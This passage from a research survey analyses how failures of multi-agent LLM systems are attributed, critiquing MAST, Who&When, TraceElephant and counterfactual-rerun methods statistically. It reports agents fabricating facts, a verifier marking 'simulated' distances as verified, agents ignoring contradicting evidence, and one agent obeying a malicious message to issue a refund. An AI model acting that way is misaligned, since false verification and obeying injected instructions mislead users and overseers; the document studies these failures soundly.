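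The comparison does not fully isolate team size, because the additional agents usually ran on different models. The failure rate did not fall even though the standard seven-agent team included GPT-OSS-120B, which was larger than any model in the basic three-agent team.

Assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect in the controlled comparisons. In the raw results, three agents with roles answered 71% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 39% for three agents that saw only the question. Much of that gain probably came from evidence, because teams with roles could include agents whose job was to retrieve or read it.

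Adding a supervisor reduced switching between answers but not the overall failure rate. On MMLU, teams of identical Qwen-14B agents failed more often than teams of identical GPT agents, mainly because the Qwen agents' answers drifted during discussion.

Premature consensus, persistent wrong framing and ignored corrections did not change measurably with team size, roles, supervision or model. These may be general weaknesses of debate. But most configurations were tested on only about 100 questions, and correcting for multiple comparisons makes moderate effects harder to detect, so smaller differences could exist.

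### Communication topology

In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 851 MAST traces to test whether failure modes are associated with communication topology, the pattern of who exchanges information with whom. They classified ChatDev as layered, Magentic-One as centralized and MetaGPT as a shared message pool, where agents publish messages for others to read.

They found a very strong statistical association (χ² = 409.9, p ≈ 10⁻⁷⁰). With this many labels, even a modest difference can produce a tiny p-value. Cramér's V is a better guide to the size of the association:

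$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N(k-1)}},$$

where $N$ is the number of labels and $k$ is the number of topologies, here three. It ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. At three to four labels per trace, V would be about 0.25 to 0.28, a moderate association.

The test also uses the wrong number of degrees of freedom. It uses 39, which corresponds to four topologies, but the sample has no decentralized systems and so covers only three, which gives 26. This error makes little difference to a result so far from chance. The test also assumes that the labels are independent, but the several labels on each run are not.

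A more serious problem is that each topology comes from only one framework. Magentic-One also worked on different tasks from the other two. The association could therefore come from topology, from other features of the frameworks, or partly from the tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that framework and topology change together in these traces.

They also built 408 traces in one framework, LangGraph, divided equally among the four topologies. This removes differences between frameworks, but the researchers deliberately introduced faults into most of these runs. The mix of failures therefore depends partly on which faults they chose and can't show how often each failure would occur naturally.

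The reported links between topology and failure type need similar caution. One such link is between layered systems and agents that ignore each other's input. In the 200 runs with Qwen2.5-Coder, however, o1 marked ignored input in only 2 ChatDev runs and 12 MetaGPT runs. The full set of 851 traces includes other models, so both results could be correct, but the pattern is not stable across models.

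Another experiment by Liu and colleagues is more useful to developers who want to apply another system's failure percentages to their own. They trained a statistical classifier to predict MAST labels from a few features of each trace. Its average F1 score across the fourteen modes was 0.490 when all the frameworks appeared in the training data, but fell to 0.226 when they held one framework out and tested on it. For the held-out framework, the classifier mostly predicted the two modes most common in its training data. It had partly learned the failure distribution of the training frameworks, which did not fit the new one.

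### What goes into the pool

MAST's overall percentages combine all of these setups. If group $g$ has $n_g$ runs, $m_g$ labels per run and a share $s_{gk}$ of its labels for mode $k$, the pooled share is

$$S_k = \frac{\sum_g n_g m_g s_{gk}}{\sum_g n_g m_g}.$$

A group therefore has more influence if it has more runs or more labels per run. The next table mixes ChatDev and MetaGPT in different proportions, using their actual label rates with Qwen2.5-Coder.

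| ChatDev runs | MetaGPT runs | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Task verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 68% | 12% | 20% |
| 100 | 100 | 56% | 13% | 31% |
| 100 | 300 | 41% | 14% | 45% |

The largest category changes from system design to verification, even though neither framework behaves differently. Pooling can also make failures look more evenly spread than they are in any one system. The three most common modes make up 77% of the labels for ChatDev with Qwen2.5-Coder and 62% for MetaGPT, but only 41% in MAST-Data as a whole. The balance between MAST's categories therefore partly results from mixing systems with different weaknesses.

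The mix of systems in MAST-Data depends on which runs the researchers collected, not on how often developers use each system. AG2 supplies 36% of the runs, MetaGPT 26%, ChatDev 20% and Magentic-One 12%. AppWorld, HyperAgent and OpenManus supply less than 2% each. Nearly half of the runs involve writing small programs. The AppWorld login failure comes from one of the smallest groups, so information withholding could be common in such systems and still have a very low overall share.

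Weak models have a disproportionate influence on the overall distribution because their runs receive more labels. CodeLlama produced 12% of the runs, but those runs received 1,381 labels, about 28% of all labels if the overall average is three per run.

The effect is largest for rare modes. In the 400 runs with open models, o1 labelled 96 cases of ignored input, 82 of them with CodeLlama. Ignored input makes up 1.9% of all labels, so the whole collection must have roughly 5,000 labels or more, an average of at least three per run. If the average is close to three, nearly every case of ignored input came from those 400 runs. If it is four, about three-quarters did. The rise in this mode's share between April and October 2025 may therefore come more from the added open models than from any change in how agents usually behave.

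*Maat* (2026) proposes rule-based checks on messages between agents and matches these checks to MAST modes. It leaves out the modes' frequencies and quotes only the current category totals, explaining that MAST's latest percentages differ from those in earlier drafts. This avoids mixing versions, but the category totals also depend on which runs are chosen.

### Newer models

The models in MAST-Data date from 2023 to early 2025, and GPT-4o alone accounts for 44% of the runs. The experiments above give little reason to expect the failure percentages to stay the same with newer models.

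Some studies have applied MAST to such models, but none offers a close replacement for its distribution. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* compared Gemini-3-Flash, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Step repetition was the most common failure for all three, as it is in MAST, but there were 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini-3-Flash. Incorrect verification occurred in 66% of Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs, 83% of Kimi-K2's and 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's. These figures warrant some caution because the study also presents MAST's overall percentages as its own, though the comparisons between models appear to be new.

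*Ask Your Advisor* provides the largest recent sample, with more than 1,600 failed runs. On SWE-bench, verification failures were common in every setup, and agents often ignored a stronger model's advice when something outside the agent decided when to consult it. Agents ignored advice much less often on τ²-bench's simulated customer-service tasks. Ignored input can therefore be more common than MAST suggests, and its frequency depends on both the task and how the agents communicate. The paper notes that several misalignment modes can occur only if agents communicate, so a setup without consultation would automatically seem better on those modes.

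Some newer systems learn their own arrangement of agents, and *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies MAST to them. The same method can produce different arrangements because of its training data or chance, so a failure distribution measured for one system may not apply after retraining. Some MAST modes also change meaning when agents represent different parties. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* points out that an action can be faithful to one party and a failure for another.

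AdaMAST shows that a failure distribution can quickly become outdated within one project. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues used a search program to repeatedly revise a system for mathematics problems, with agents running on GPT-5.4-mini. By the 92nd round, 12 of 28 earlier failure codes no longer appeared. As the program added roles, role-specific failures grew from 39.8% to 46.9% of the total, while failures of mathematical knowledge fell from 32.0% to 25.5%. The model and the type of task stayed the same throughout. However, this was a single search, and AdaMAST also revised its taxonomy along the way, so some of the change may come from the new labels.

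## Whether the labels name causes

Developers can use failure modes to choose a repair only if the modes help explain why runs fail. An annotator can correctly label a repeated step in a run that failed for another reason. Researchers can look for labels that explain little by checking whether they appear as often in successful runs, or whether one label follows from many different earlier faults. To show that a label names a cause, however, they have to change the labeled behavior and rerun the system.

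### Errors in successful debates

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* used a model to annotate 500 successful debates. The model found at least one error in 91.2% of them, and an average of 2.4 errors per debate. The presence of an error is therefore, by itself, a poor explanation for a wrong answer. The table compares these debates with 2,277 failed ones, weighted to the same mix of tasks.

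| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and task understanding | 35% | 35% |
| Tool and evidence use | 39% | 38% |
| Consensus and decision | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery and correction | 37% | 94% |
| Coordination and orchestration | 14% | 53% |
| Premature consensus (a consensus error) | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing (a recovery error) | 8% | 60% |

The researchers conclude that successful debates differ from failed ones mainly in whether the agents recover from their mistakes. The comparison is less even than the table suggests because the labeling model had different instructions for each group. For successful debates, a neutral prompt hid the outcome and allowed the model to report no errors. For failed debates, the prompt revealed the failure, instructed the model to explain how each agent had contributed to it, and required several tags. Failed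 debates would probably have received more labels even if the agents had behaved the same way in both groups.

The instructions may also explain why reasoning errors look equally common in both groups. The prompt for failed debates did not mention these errors, so the model may have missed some that the neutral prompt would have caught. For this kind of reason, the researchers interpret only the large gaps. The matching 35% figures likewise don't show that reasoning matters equally little in both groups.

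### Labels that partly restate the outcome

Some definitions refer to the result of the debate. For example, "failed recovery after disagreement" applies when agents notice a disagreement but do not turn it into a correct final answer, so on a strict reading it cannot apply to a successful debate.

The label "persistent wrong framing" has a similar problem. Suppose one agent objects to the group's reading of a question and the others keep their reading. This behavior gets the label only if the group's reading was wrong, so the label would be more common in failed debates whatever had caused the failures. Hiding the outcome from the model that assigns the labels helps only partly, because a capable model can often work out the right answer.

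An appendix to *Understanding Communication Failures* contains a fairer comparison. It uses 152 pairs of debates, each with one correct and one incorrect debate on the same question. A different model, GPT-6-luna, labeled the debates without seeing the outcome or the reference answer. The researchers also redefined failed recovery so that it no longer refers to the correct answer. The label now applies if agents never settle a visible disagreement on its merits, for instance because they follow the majority or one side stops arguing.

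Under these conditions, GPT-6-luna labeled 134 of 304 debates with premature consensus and 136 of 303 with failed recovery. Both labels were split nearly evenly between correct and incorrect debates. The earlier gap for premature consensus, 20% against 71%, had almost disappeared. Chance is unlikely to explain this change, since the margin of error on a difference between groups of this size is about 11 percentage points.

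This may be because the annotator no longer knew which debates had failed, or because the pairing removed differences in difficulty between questions. Difficulty probably matters, because debates that ended after one round were right 82% of the time and longer ones 46%. The study can't separate the two effects, and the definition of premature consensus also became stricter.

Premature consensus could still cause particular failures. Early agreement tends to preserve whatever answer the group already has, which does harm only if that answer is wrong. A developer who forced every group to keep arguing might therefore correct some wrong answers but lose some right ones. On ethical questions, groups already lost more right answers through discussion than they gained.

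### The "fatal" modes in MAST

Cemri and colleagues made a similar comparison for ChatDev and MetaGPT, using labels that o1 assigned without access to the outcomes. They call some failure modes more "fatal" than others, and give as examples unawareness of termination conditions and information withholding, which appear almost exclusively in failed runs. They consider verification failures non-fatal because successful runs often have them too.

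The paper gives percentages without the number of runs, but the percentages make it possible to infer the numbers. Every figure for successful ChatDev runs is a multiple of 10%, and every figure for failed ones is a multiple of 5%, which suggests 10 and 20 runs. The MetaGPT figures fit 12 successful and 18 failed runs. Both totals are 30, the number of runs per framework whose results people checked. Combining the frameworks gives these counts:

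| Failure mode | Successful runs (of 22) | Failed runs (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of termination conditions | 0 | 4 |
| Information withholding | 0 | 2 |
| Loss of conversation history | 0 | 2 |
| Conversation reset | 0 | 2 |
| Premature termination | 0 | 2 |
| Disobey task specification | 6 | 8 |
| Incorrect verification | 4 | 10 |
| No or incomplete verification | 3 | 3 |

If these counts are right, the evidence that information withholding is fatal consists of two runs, one in each framework. Even if withholding were unrelated to the outcome, there would be about a 40% chance that both runs failed, because most runs did. For unawareness of termination conditions, the corresponding chance is 15%. Three other modes have the same counts as withholding, so the evidence that they are fatal is equally strong.

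Cemri and colleagues also conclude that failed runs have more failures overall. The counts work out to 1.3 labels per failed run and 1.0 per successful run. With 60 runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The six successful runs labeled "disobey task specification" are puzzling. Either the people who judged the programs accepted some that were missing a requirement, or o1 applied the label wrongly. In the first case, the label could be accurate but not explain any failure that a success rate measures.

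### From the label back to the first fault

Wang and colleagues traced failed runs to the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. They studied 95 runs, 88 from the Who&When dataset and 7 from MAST's human-labeled traces. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each run in full and completed a form with 38 fields, including the origin of the fault, its kind, and any evidence against it. For each answer that identified a step, Claude had to cite a specific place in the log so that a reader could check it.

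In the Who&When runs, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the visible symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run's length later. An annotator who looked mainly at the end of the log would often be reading far from where the fault began.

Claude also assigned MAST modes to the same runs, an average of 2.9 each. The 44 runs with incorrect verification had five kinds of origin, in proportions fairly close to those for all the runs:

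| Kind of origin | All 95 runs | 44 runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 42% | 36% |
| Fabricated fact or result | 26% | 36% |
| Misread or dropped observation | 11% | 9% |
| Corrupted handoff between agents | 8% | 14% |
| Defective task description | 4% | 5% |
| Faulty tool or external system | 8% | 0% |

A developer would learn little from this label alone about where the trouble in a run began. The repair could also differ from run to run. One verifier needed to check the source of a claimed fact, while another needed to check whether it was working on the user's actual task.

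Wang and colleagues argue that MAST modes in general do not identify where a control would have to act, but their figures show that some modes are more informative than others. Of the 15 runs with task derailment, 9 began when a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted task. Across all 95 runs, 10 began that way, so the probability of this origin is 60% among runs with task derailment, compared with 11% overall. A developer who saw task derailment in one of these teams would have good reason to inspect the first handoff.

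A label can still name a cause when the failures it covers have many origins. A verifier is supposed to catch every kind of error, so its failures will follow many kinds of error. In some of the 44 runs, a competent check might have prevented the failure whatever its origin. Wang and colleagues treat the verifier's mistake as a symptom because they look for the earliest fault, but an engineer responsible for the final check could reasonably call it a cause.

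### Evidence that agents did not use

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued as before. In one case, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Together, these 60 runs make up 88% of those with evidence. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs.

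This suggests that many failures could have been prevented with information the system already had. But the 88% comes entirely from failed runs. Runs in which agents notice contradicting evidence and recover are more likely to succeed, which excludes them from the sample. Calculating the same percentage for successful runs would show whether ignoring evidence is more common in failed ones.

Wang and colleagues also report that agents responded to a problem in 34 runs but never fully removed the error. Their method almost guarantees this result, because it counts a fault as the origin only if its consequences last until the failure.

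Since Claude did all the annotation, the results also depend on how well it identifies origins. Wang and colleagues give no figure for agreement between human annotators, and they expect that a human check would change some of the kinds. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, people working independently on a comparable task reached a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement beyond chance, like kappa) of 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step. Even people, then, disagree fairly often about where a failure began.

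A comparison with Who&When's human labels is somewhat reassuring. The step Claude chose as the origin was within one step of the human choice in 66% of the short runs and 45% of the long ones. Two steps chosen at random would be that close about 31% of the time in a 9-step run and 9% of the time in a 33-step run, the median lengths of the short and long runs. The agreement in the long runs is therefore stronger evidence that Claude and the human annotators were responding to the same events.

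In 37 of the 88 runs, however, Claude chose an earlier step than the human annotators. Often a plan already contained the wrong assumption, and the step the annotators chose only acted on it. The human label is supposed to mark the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run, so it is too late if correcting the plan would have been enough. But the agents might have made the same mistake anyway, in which case Claude's choice is too early, and nobody can tell which is true by reading the log more carefully.

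### Changing one step and running the system again

*Who Broke the System?* (2026) describes the experiment that could settle it. Researchers keep the run unchanged up to a chosen step, replace the agent's action there with the correct one, and let the same agents continue. Because language models do not always respond in the same way, they need to do this many times and compare the results with reruns in which they keep the original action. The effect of correcting step $t$ is

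$$\Delta_t = P(\text{success} \mid t \text{ corrected}) - P(\text{success} \mid t \text{ unchanged}).$$

If the system succeeds in 40% of unchanged reruns, one success after a correction is very little evidence that the correction worked. Even with 20 corrected and 20 unchanged reruns, the margin of error on the difference in success rates can be as high as 31 percentage points.

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) has the agent choose again at a given step instead of supplying the correct action. This avoids having to decide what the correct action is, but the agent also makes all its later choices again. An irrelevant early step can therefore seem important because the rerun gave the agent another chance at the step that mattered. To correct for this, Shah selects the latest step at which choosing again still has a measurable effect. In an example where a customer-service agent obeys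 a malicious message and issues a refund, that step is the decision to refund, not the call that issued it.

Shah's rule finds the last point at which a different choice could still make the run succeed, while Wang and colleagues look for the first fault. In the AppWorld login failure, Wang's approach would probably pick out the supervisor's first instruction, which gave the wrong kind of username. Shah's might pick out a later message in which the supervisor could still have asked about the format. A developer could use Wang's result to prevent the problem and Shah's to stop it before the run fails. Shah has tested the method only on artificial cases with known causes.

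Experiments that change one step at a time can mislead when faults combine. If a run fails only when two steps both go wrong, correcting either one rescues it, so each seems fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over the possible combinations of the other steps. In a simulated case of this kind, the two faulty steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step received almost nothing. If instead either fault alone is enough to cause failure, correcting only one doesn't rescue the run, so neither seems responsible. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) likewise objects that single-step interventions can't capture errors that several steps contribute to.

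### Results from edited runs

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) looked for the steps responsible for failure in 1,299 failed runs by single agents. For each step, a model proposed three small corrections, and the step counted as responsible if at least one of them turned the failure into a success. The corrections repaired 42.7% of the runs.

This figure does not mean that 42.7% of the runs failed because of one step. Bonagiri and colleagues re-executed the edited runs for only one of their four benchmarks, MBPP, a set of Python programming problems, and predicted the outcomes for the other three. The MBPP repair rate was 41.2%, but the published counts give 523 successes and 488 failures among only 947 tasks, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. A repair also counted if any of three attempts succeeded, so some successes could be due to luck. If each attempt had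 a 20% chance of rescuing the run for reasons unrelated to the chosen step, at least one of the three would do so 49% of the time.

An edit can also work without correcting the original fault. Self-Refine, in which a model revises its own answer, repaired 80.3% of the failures on MBPP without first looking for a responsible step. Its changes were larger than CausalFlow's. A high repair rate is therefore poor evidence of a correct diagnosis, especially when the edits are large enough to replace much of the solution.

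In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a model to divide each log from a team of agents wherever the team had made a new plan, and to propose a faulty step in each part. DoVer then edited the plan or an instruction from the supervising agent and ran the system from that point. With Magentic-One, this turned 18% of failed attempts on AssistantBench, a set of web tasks, and 28% of those on GAIA into successes.

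DoVer's interventions confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the proposed explanations and left the rest undecided. A failed repair does not always rule out the suspected step as the cause, because the edit may have been poor or another agent may have been unable to carry out the new instruction. For instance, DoVer could tell a web-browsing agent to search within a page, but could not add that ability if the agent lacked it.

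Ma, Zhang and colleagues also found that any of several edits could repair the same run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that one failed run can have several plausible causes, depending on which strategy an annotator thinks the agents should have followed. A label may therefore name a real cause but not the only one.

These methods test individual steps, but researchers could test a failure mode with a similar experiment. They would draw a random sample of runs with that label and change only the labeled behavior. In the login run, for example, they could test information withholding by adding one sentence to the phone agent's report, stating that the username must be a phone number.

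The supervisor would then have to respond to the new message. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a method for ordinary conversations that changes one of the model's responses and replays the user's recorded messages. Replaying the supervisor's recorded replies would not work here because they treat the password or email address as wrong, so the login would fail again however clearly the phone agent had explained the format.

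Suppose the corrected runs succeeded 60% of the time and unchanged reruns 20%. The correction would then have led to success in at least half of the runs that would otherwise have failed again, since $(0.60 - 0.20)/0.80 = 0.5$. AppWorld would be convenient for this test because its applications are simulated, whereas rerunning an agent that sends real emails or makes real payments could repeat those actions. Shah's method does not cover such tools.

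## How many failures have no single faulty agent

Adding the username format to the phone agent's report might well make the failed AppWorld login succeed. That would show that the omission helped cause the failure, but not that the phone agent alone was at fault, because the supervisor might also have prevented the failure by asking a question. Counting the failures with "no single faulty agent" first requires choosing among three meanings of that phrase.

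"No single faulty agent" can mean that no agent is at fault, because every agent followed its instructions and the run still failed. AG2's ribbon problem comes close to this. The assistant correctly replied that the problem had no answer, and the agent managing the conversation sent its usual message asking for one. The phrase can also mean that two agents made mistakes and the run failed only because both did. Finally, it can mean that the fault lies outside the agents, in the brief or the harness. In the PraisonAI handoff, for example, the software added the user's message to the history too late for the receiving agent to read it.

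The meanings overlap. A developer could call the ribbon failure an outside fault, because a person designed the message that left the assistant no way to finish. A harness can also crash in a run where an agent has already made a serious mistake.

Whether an agent is at fault depends on how demanding its instructions are. Cemri and colleagues instructed the AppWorld specialists to ask the supervisor when in doubt. The phone agent followed that instruction, so on a strict reading it was not at fault. *CooperBench* (2026), which tests pairs of coding agents, uses a far more demanding prompt. Each agent must share its approach early, specify the exact lines it will edit, and send a final summary before it stops. An agent that withheld these details would clearly be at fault. If AppWorld had a similar rule, the phone agent would be at fault for the failed login even if it behaved as before.

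### The range that MAST allows

MAST has no label for a failure without a faulty agent. The nearest substitute is to add up the three modes that involve more than one party: information withholding, ignored input and failing to ask for clarification. In failing to ask for clarification, the other party could be the user. The three modes make up 9.55% of all labels in the October 2025 figures.

Inter-agent misalignment accounts for about 32% of failures, but two-fifths of those are reasoning-action mismatches, which one agent can commit alone. Adding the system design category brings the total to almost 77%, which would be the right figure only if the design were at fault for every broken requirement and every repeated step.

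These are shares of labels, and the share of runs is harder to pin down. If mode $k$ has a share $s_k$ of the labels and runs have $m$ labels on average, the share of runs $Q$ with at least one mode from a group lies within

$$\max_k\,(m s_k) \;\le\; Q \;\le\; \min\Big(1,\; m\sum_k s_k\Big).$$

The lower limit applies if every run with one of the rarer modes also has the most common one, and the upper limit applies if no run has more than one mode from the group. MAST-Data probably averages at least three labels per run, so the table uses three.

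| Modes counted | Share of labels | Possible share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Information withholding and ignored input | 2.75% | 6% to 8% |
| The same two, plus failing to ask for clarification | 9.55% | 20% to 29% |
| All inter-agent misalignment | 32.35% | 40% to 97% |
| Misalignment and system design | 76.55% | 47% to 100% |

The true share of failures with no single faulty agent could be lower or higher than the labels' range of 20% to 29%. It could be lower because an exchange between two agents can go wrong when only one of them is at fault, as when an agent disregards a clear warning from another. But a joint fault can also have labels that do not mention a second agent, which would make the true share higher. MetaGPT's chess program, for example, had both missing rules and weak tests, but neither of the run's labels is counted in the 9.55%.

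### Who&When and the decisive error

A dataset that names the agents responsible for each failure seems better suited to the question. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known one, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench. Of these, 126 come from teams that the CaptainAgent program assembled for each question, and 58 come from Magentic-One. Each label names a responsible agent and a step, and explains the mistake.

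The formal definition starts from a mistake, written as a pair $(i,t)$ for agent $i$ at step $t$. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run after someone replaces the mistaken action with a correct one. The mistake is a decisive error if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

A run can have several decisive errors. The dataset labels only the earliest, as in the scheme Ma and colleagues use for workflows, so it can't show how many other corrections would also have worked.

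Zhang and colleagues' definition leaves the steps before the correction unchanged but adjusts the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that correcting the first mistake in a run always rescues the run, because everything afterward is then correct too. The first mistake would be decisive even if the agents had repaired it one step later and failed for another reason. The annotators evidently did not apply the definition this way, since their task was to find the most severe mistakes, the ones that led directly to the failure. The steps they labeled may therefore differ from the steps that meet the definition.

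Three experts labeled the logs in three rounds. In the first, they divided the logs among themselves, named an agent, a step and a reason for each, and marked the labels they were unsure about. These made up 15% to 30% of each expert's labels. In the second round, the experts discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, without using majority votes. In the third, each expert checked another's labels for consistency. The work took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per log.

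The instructions required experts to name "the single erroneous agent primarily responsible" for the failure, so they could not answer "none" or "both", however long they discussed it. Zhang and colleagues report that several agents make mistakes in many of the runs, and that choosing the most severe one can be subjective. All 184 runs are labeled with one responsible agent because the format required it, so the labels do not show how often one agent is solely at fault.

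The login shows what a decisive error can establish. Either agent could probably have rescued the run, so both made decisive errors. The label would go to the supervisor only because its first instruction came earlier. To find out whether a fault is joint, researchers would need to correct two suspected mistakes separately and then together:

| Correct only mistake A | Correct only mistake B | Correct both | Likely explanation |
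|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | Success | Mistake A was enough to cause the failure, and B was not |
| Success | Success | Success | Joint fault: the run fails only if both mistakes occur |
| Failure | Failure | Success | Either mistake was enough to cause the failure |
| Failure | Failure | Failure | Something else was wrong, perhaps outside the agents |

Who&When cannot distinguish the first two rows when A comes first, because its label would be A in both. The third row would have no decisive error, since the run would still fail if the same agents continued after a single correction, but the experts still had to name one.

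### Blaming the last chance instead of the first mistake

TraceElephant, the dataset introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, also names one responsible party per failure, but it uses almost the opposite rule. It looks for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the set of ways in which the run could continue after step $t$, then

$$t^{*} = \min\{\,t : \text{every continuation in } \mathcal{C}_t \text{ fails}\,\}.$$

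Suppose an agent makes up a fact, and a verifier fails to catch it two steps later. TraceElephant attributes the failure to the verifier, because the run was still recoverable until the verifier missed the error. Under Who&When's formula, the agent that made up the fact is responsible. Both mistakes were necessary for the failure, but each rule identifies only one of them.

The two datasets cover many of the same systems and tasks, since both contain CaptainAgent and Magentic-One runs on GAIA and AssistantBench. A difference in how often planners or verifiers are labeled at fault could therefore come from the labeling rules alone. Researchers could label the same runs under both rules. A run where the rules select different agents is a good candidate for a joint fault, and checking only those runs would take far less work than rerunning every step.

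TraceElephant also records what each agent received, which Who&When mostly leaves out. Without an agent's input, a reader often can't tell whether the agent ignored a fact or never received it, and so whether the agent is at fault. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports that at least 21% of the 184 Who&When failures (about 39) can't be reliably attributed from the agents' outputs alone. Supplying the missing inputs and descriptions of the system raised a model-based method's accuracy from 54% to 66% in identifying the responsible party and from 17% to 30% in identifying the step.

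Even with complete inputs, TraceElephant cannot show how many failures lack a single faulty agent, because it gives each of its 220 failures exactly one label. Of these failures, 44 come from SWE-Agent, which is a single agent, so the "component" labeled responsible is a function such as planning or tool use.

### When experts may blame several steps

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* drops the requirement to attribute each failure to a single step. Three experts independently read 289 logs from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent teams and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. For each marked step, they wrote down what the agent should have done instead.

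All three experts marked 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The last figure overstates their disagreement because it counts a step once even if all three marked it. When one expert marked a step, a given colleague had also marked it about 48% of the time. Still, roughly a third of all marks were on steps that only one expert marked.

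These figures measure disagreement between readers, not joint fault. In the paper's main example, one reader expects the agents to search the web first, and another accepts an attempt to solve the problem with code. The two readers blame different steps, but each may believe that a single agent caused the failure. Conversely, three readers could all agree that two agents were at fault.

Every step belongs to one agent, so the same annotations could be used to calculate the share of runs in which a single expert marked mistakes by two different agents. Taken separately for each expert, this share would measure joint fault better than the share of disputed steps does. It would still include mistakes that did not affect the outcome, but it would not count disagreement between experts as joint fault.

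The paper also argues that language models seemed bad at attribution mainly because earlier tests accepted only one answer. On Who&When, GPT-4o named the agreed agent in 51% to 55% of runs when it read a whole log at once, but the agreed step in only 4% to 14%. On the new dataset, all six models tested ranked the suspicious steps much better than chance. Allowing several answers probably explains part of the improvement. But the ranking score gives credit for any step an expert marked, and the models were different and mostly newer, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty came from the single-answer format.

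### Outside faults and second faults

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct figures for faults outside the agents. They used a language model to trace 95 failed runs back to their earliest fault. Four runs (4%) began with a defective task description, seven (7%) with a faulty tool or interface, and one with a fault in an external system, for a total of 12 runs (13%). If the sample were random, the margin of error would put the true share between about 7% and 21%, before allowing for annotation mistakes.

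Another eight runs (8%) began with a coordination fault, usually a corrupted handoff. Including them would raise the total to 21%, but most of them fit poorly under outside faults because a single agent was at fault. For example, when a CaptainAgent manager, which is itself an agent, passed on a garbled task, its experts could do everything asked of them and still answer the wrong question.

In the remaining 75 runs, the earliest fault was an agent's own, but the agent was not necessarily solely responsible. In 34 of the 95 runs (36%), the annotator recorded a second, causally independent fault that also contributed to the failure. In 8 of these 34 runs, the second fault was in the harness.

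The 36% can include runs in which one agent made two unrelated mistakes, so it is not the share of runs with two faulty agents. It also leaves out most joint faults like the one in the login example. There, the supervisor's instruction caused a refusal, and the phone agent responded to the refusal with an incomplete report. Because the second mistake followed from the first, an annotator looking for independent faults would probably record only the first.

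The clearest case of a fault outside the agents is in the raw Who&When logs. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%), the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, and the run crashed. In 25 of these, the script around the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. None of the 126 CaptainAgent runs ended this way. A program found the crashes by matching text in the logs, so these counts do not depend on the annotator's judgment.

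The experts who labeled Who&When blamed the orchestrator for 4 of the 25 runs and another agent, usually the web surfer, for the other 21. A method that always selected the web surfer would therefore score well on these runs without detecting the crash. Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks mark such runs and report them separately.

The experts' labels may still be right. Wang and colleagues annotated 29 of the Magentic-One runs in full, 16 of which ended with an answer from the harness. They did not record the final crash as the earliest fault in any of them. Something else had already gone wrong, and the web surfer may have been far from a correct answer by then. But the crash removed any remaining chance of recovery. Only rerunning the agents without the crash would show how many of the 26 runs would have succeeded.

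Such crashes can also be avoidable. Sun and colleagues found that harmless drawings of mazes sometimes triggered a content filter in their experiments. Their code retried the request up to six times, and they changed how it drew the mazes. If a harness stops after one refusal, a false alarm can make the run fail, and someone reading only the agents' messages might blame whichever agent sent the last one.

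### One agent with all the information

Researchers can test whether the same model succeeds alone instead of assigning blame. In Sun and colleagues' split puzzles, pairs scored an average of about 28% lower than a single agent with the complete puzzle.

Some of that loss might have come from combining two incomplete descriptions, which is hard even for a single agent. Sun and colleagues therefore gave one agent both halves in the same incomplete form the pair had received. The last column of the table is calculated from their average scores.

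| Kind of puzzle | One agent, complete puzzle | One agent, both halves | Two agents, one half each | Share of the pair's missing score due to coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 48% |
| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 57% |
| Constraints, such as schedules | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 39% |

A single agent with both halves kept 93% to 97% of its score on the complete puzzle, so combining the descriptions was fairly easy. Coordination accounts for 80% to 86% of the gap between one agent with the complete puzzle and a pair. But pairs also failed for reasons that would have affected one agent, so coordination explains roughly half of all the points they missed.

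That half still includes failures where one agent is obviously at fault. In one street-map puzzle, an agent swapped the rows and columns when describing its walls, so it reported walls that did not exist. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the two agreed on a route based on them. The first agent is the natural one to call faulty, even though its partner missed a chance to catch the error.

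In a logic puzzle, two agents alternated announcing clues for seven turns, and neither asked the other for a specific fact. They got one of twelve answers right. It would be hard to say which was more at fault. Neither had been told to ask questions, so a developer could reasonably say that both had followed their instructions.

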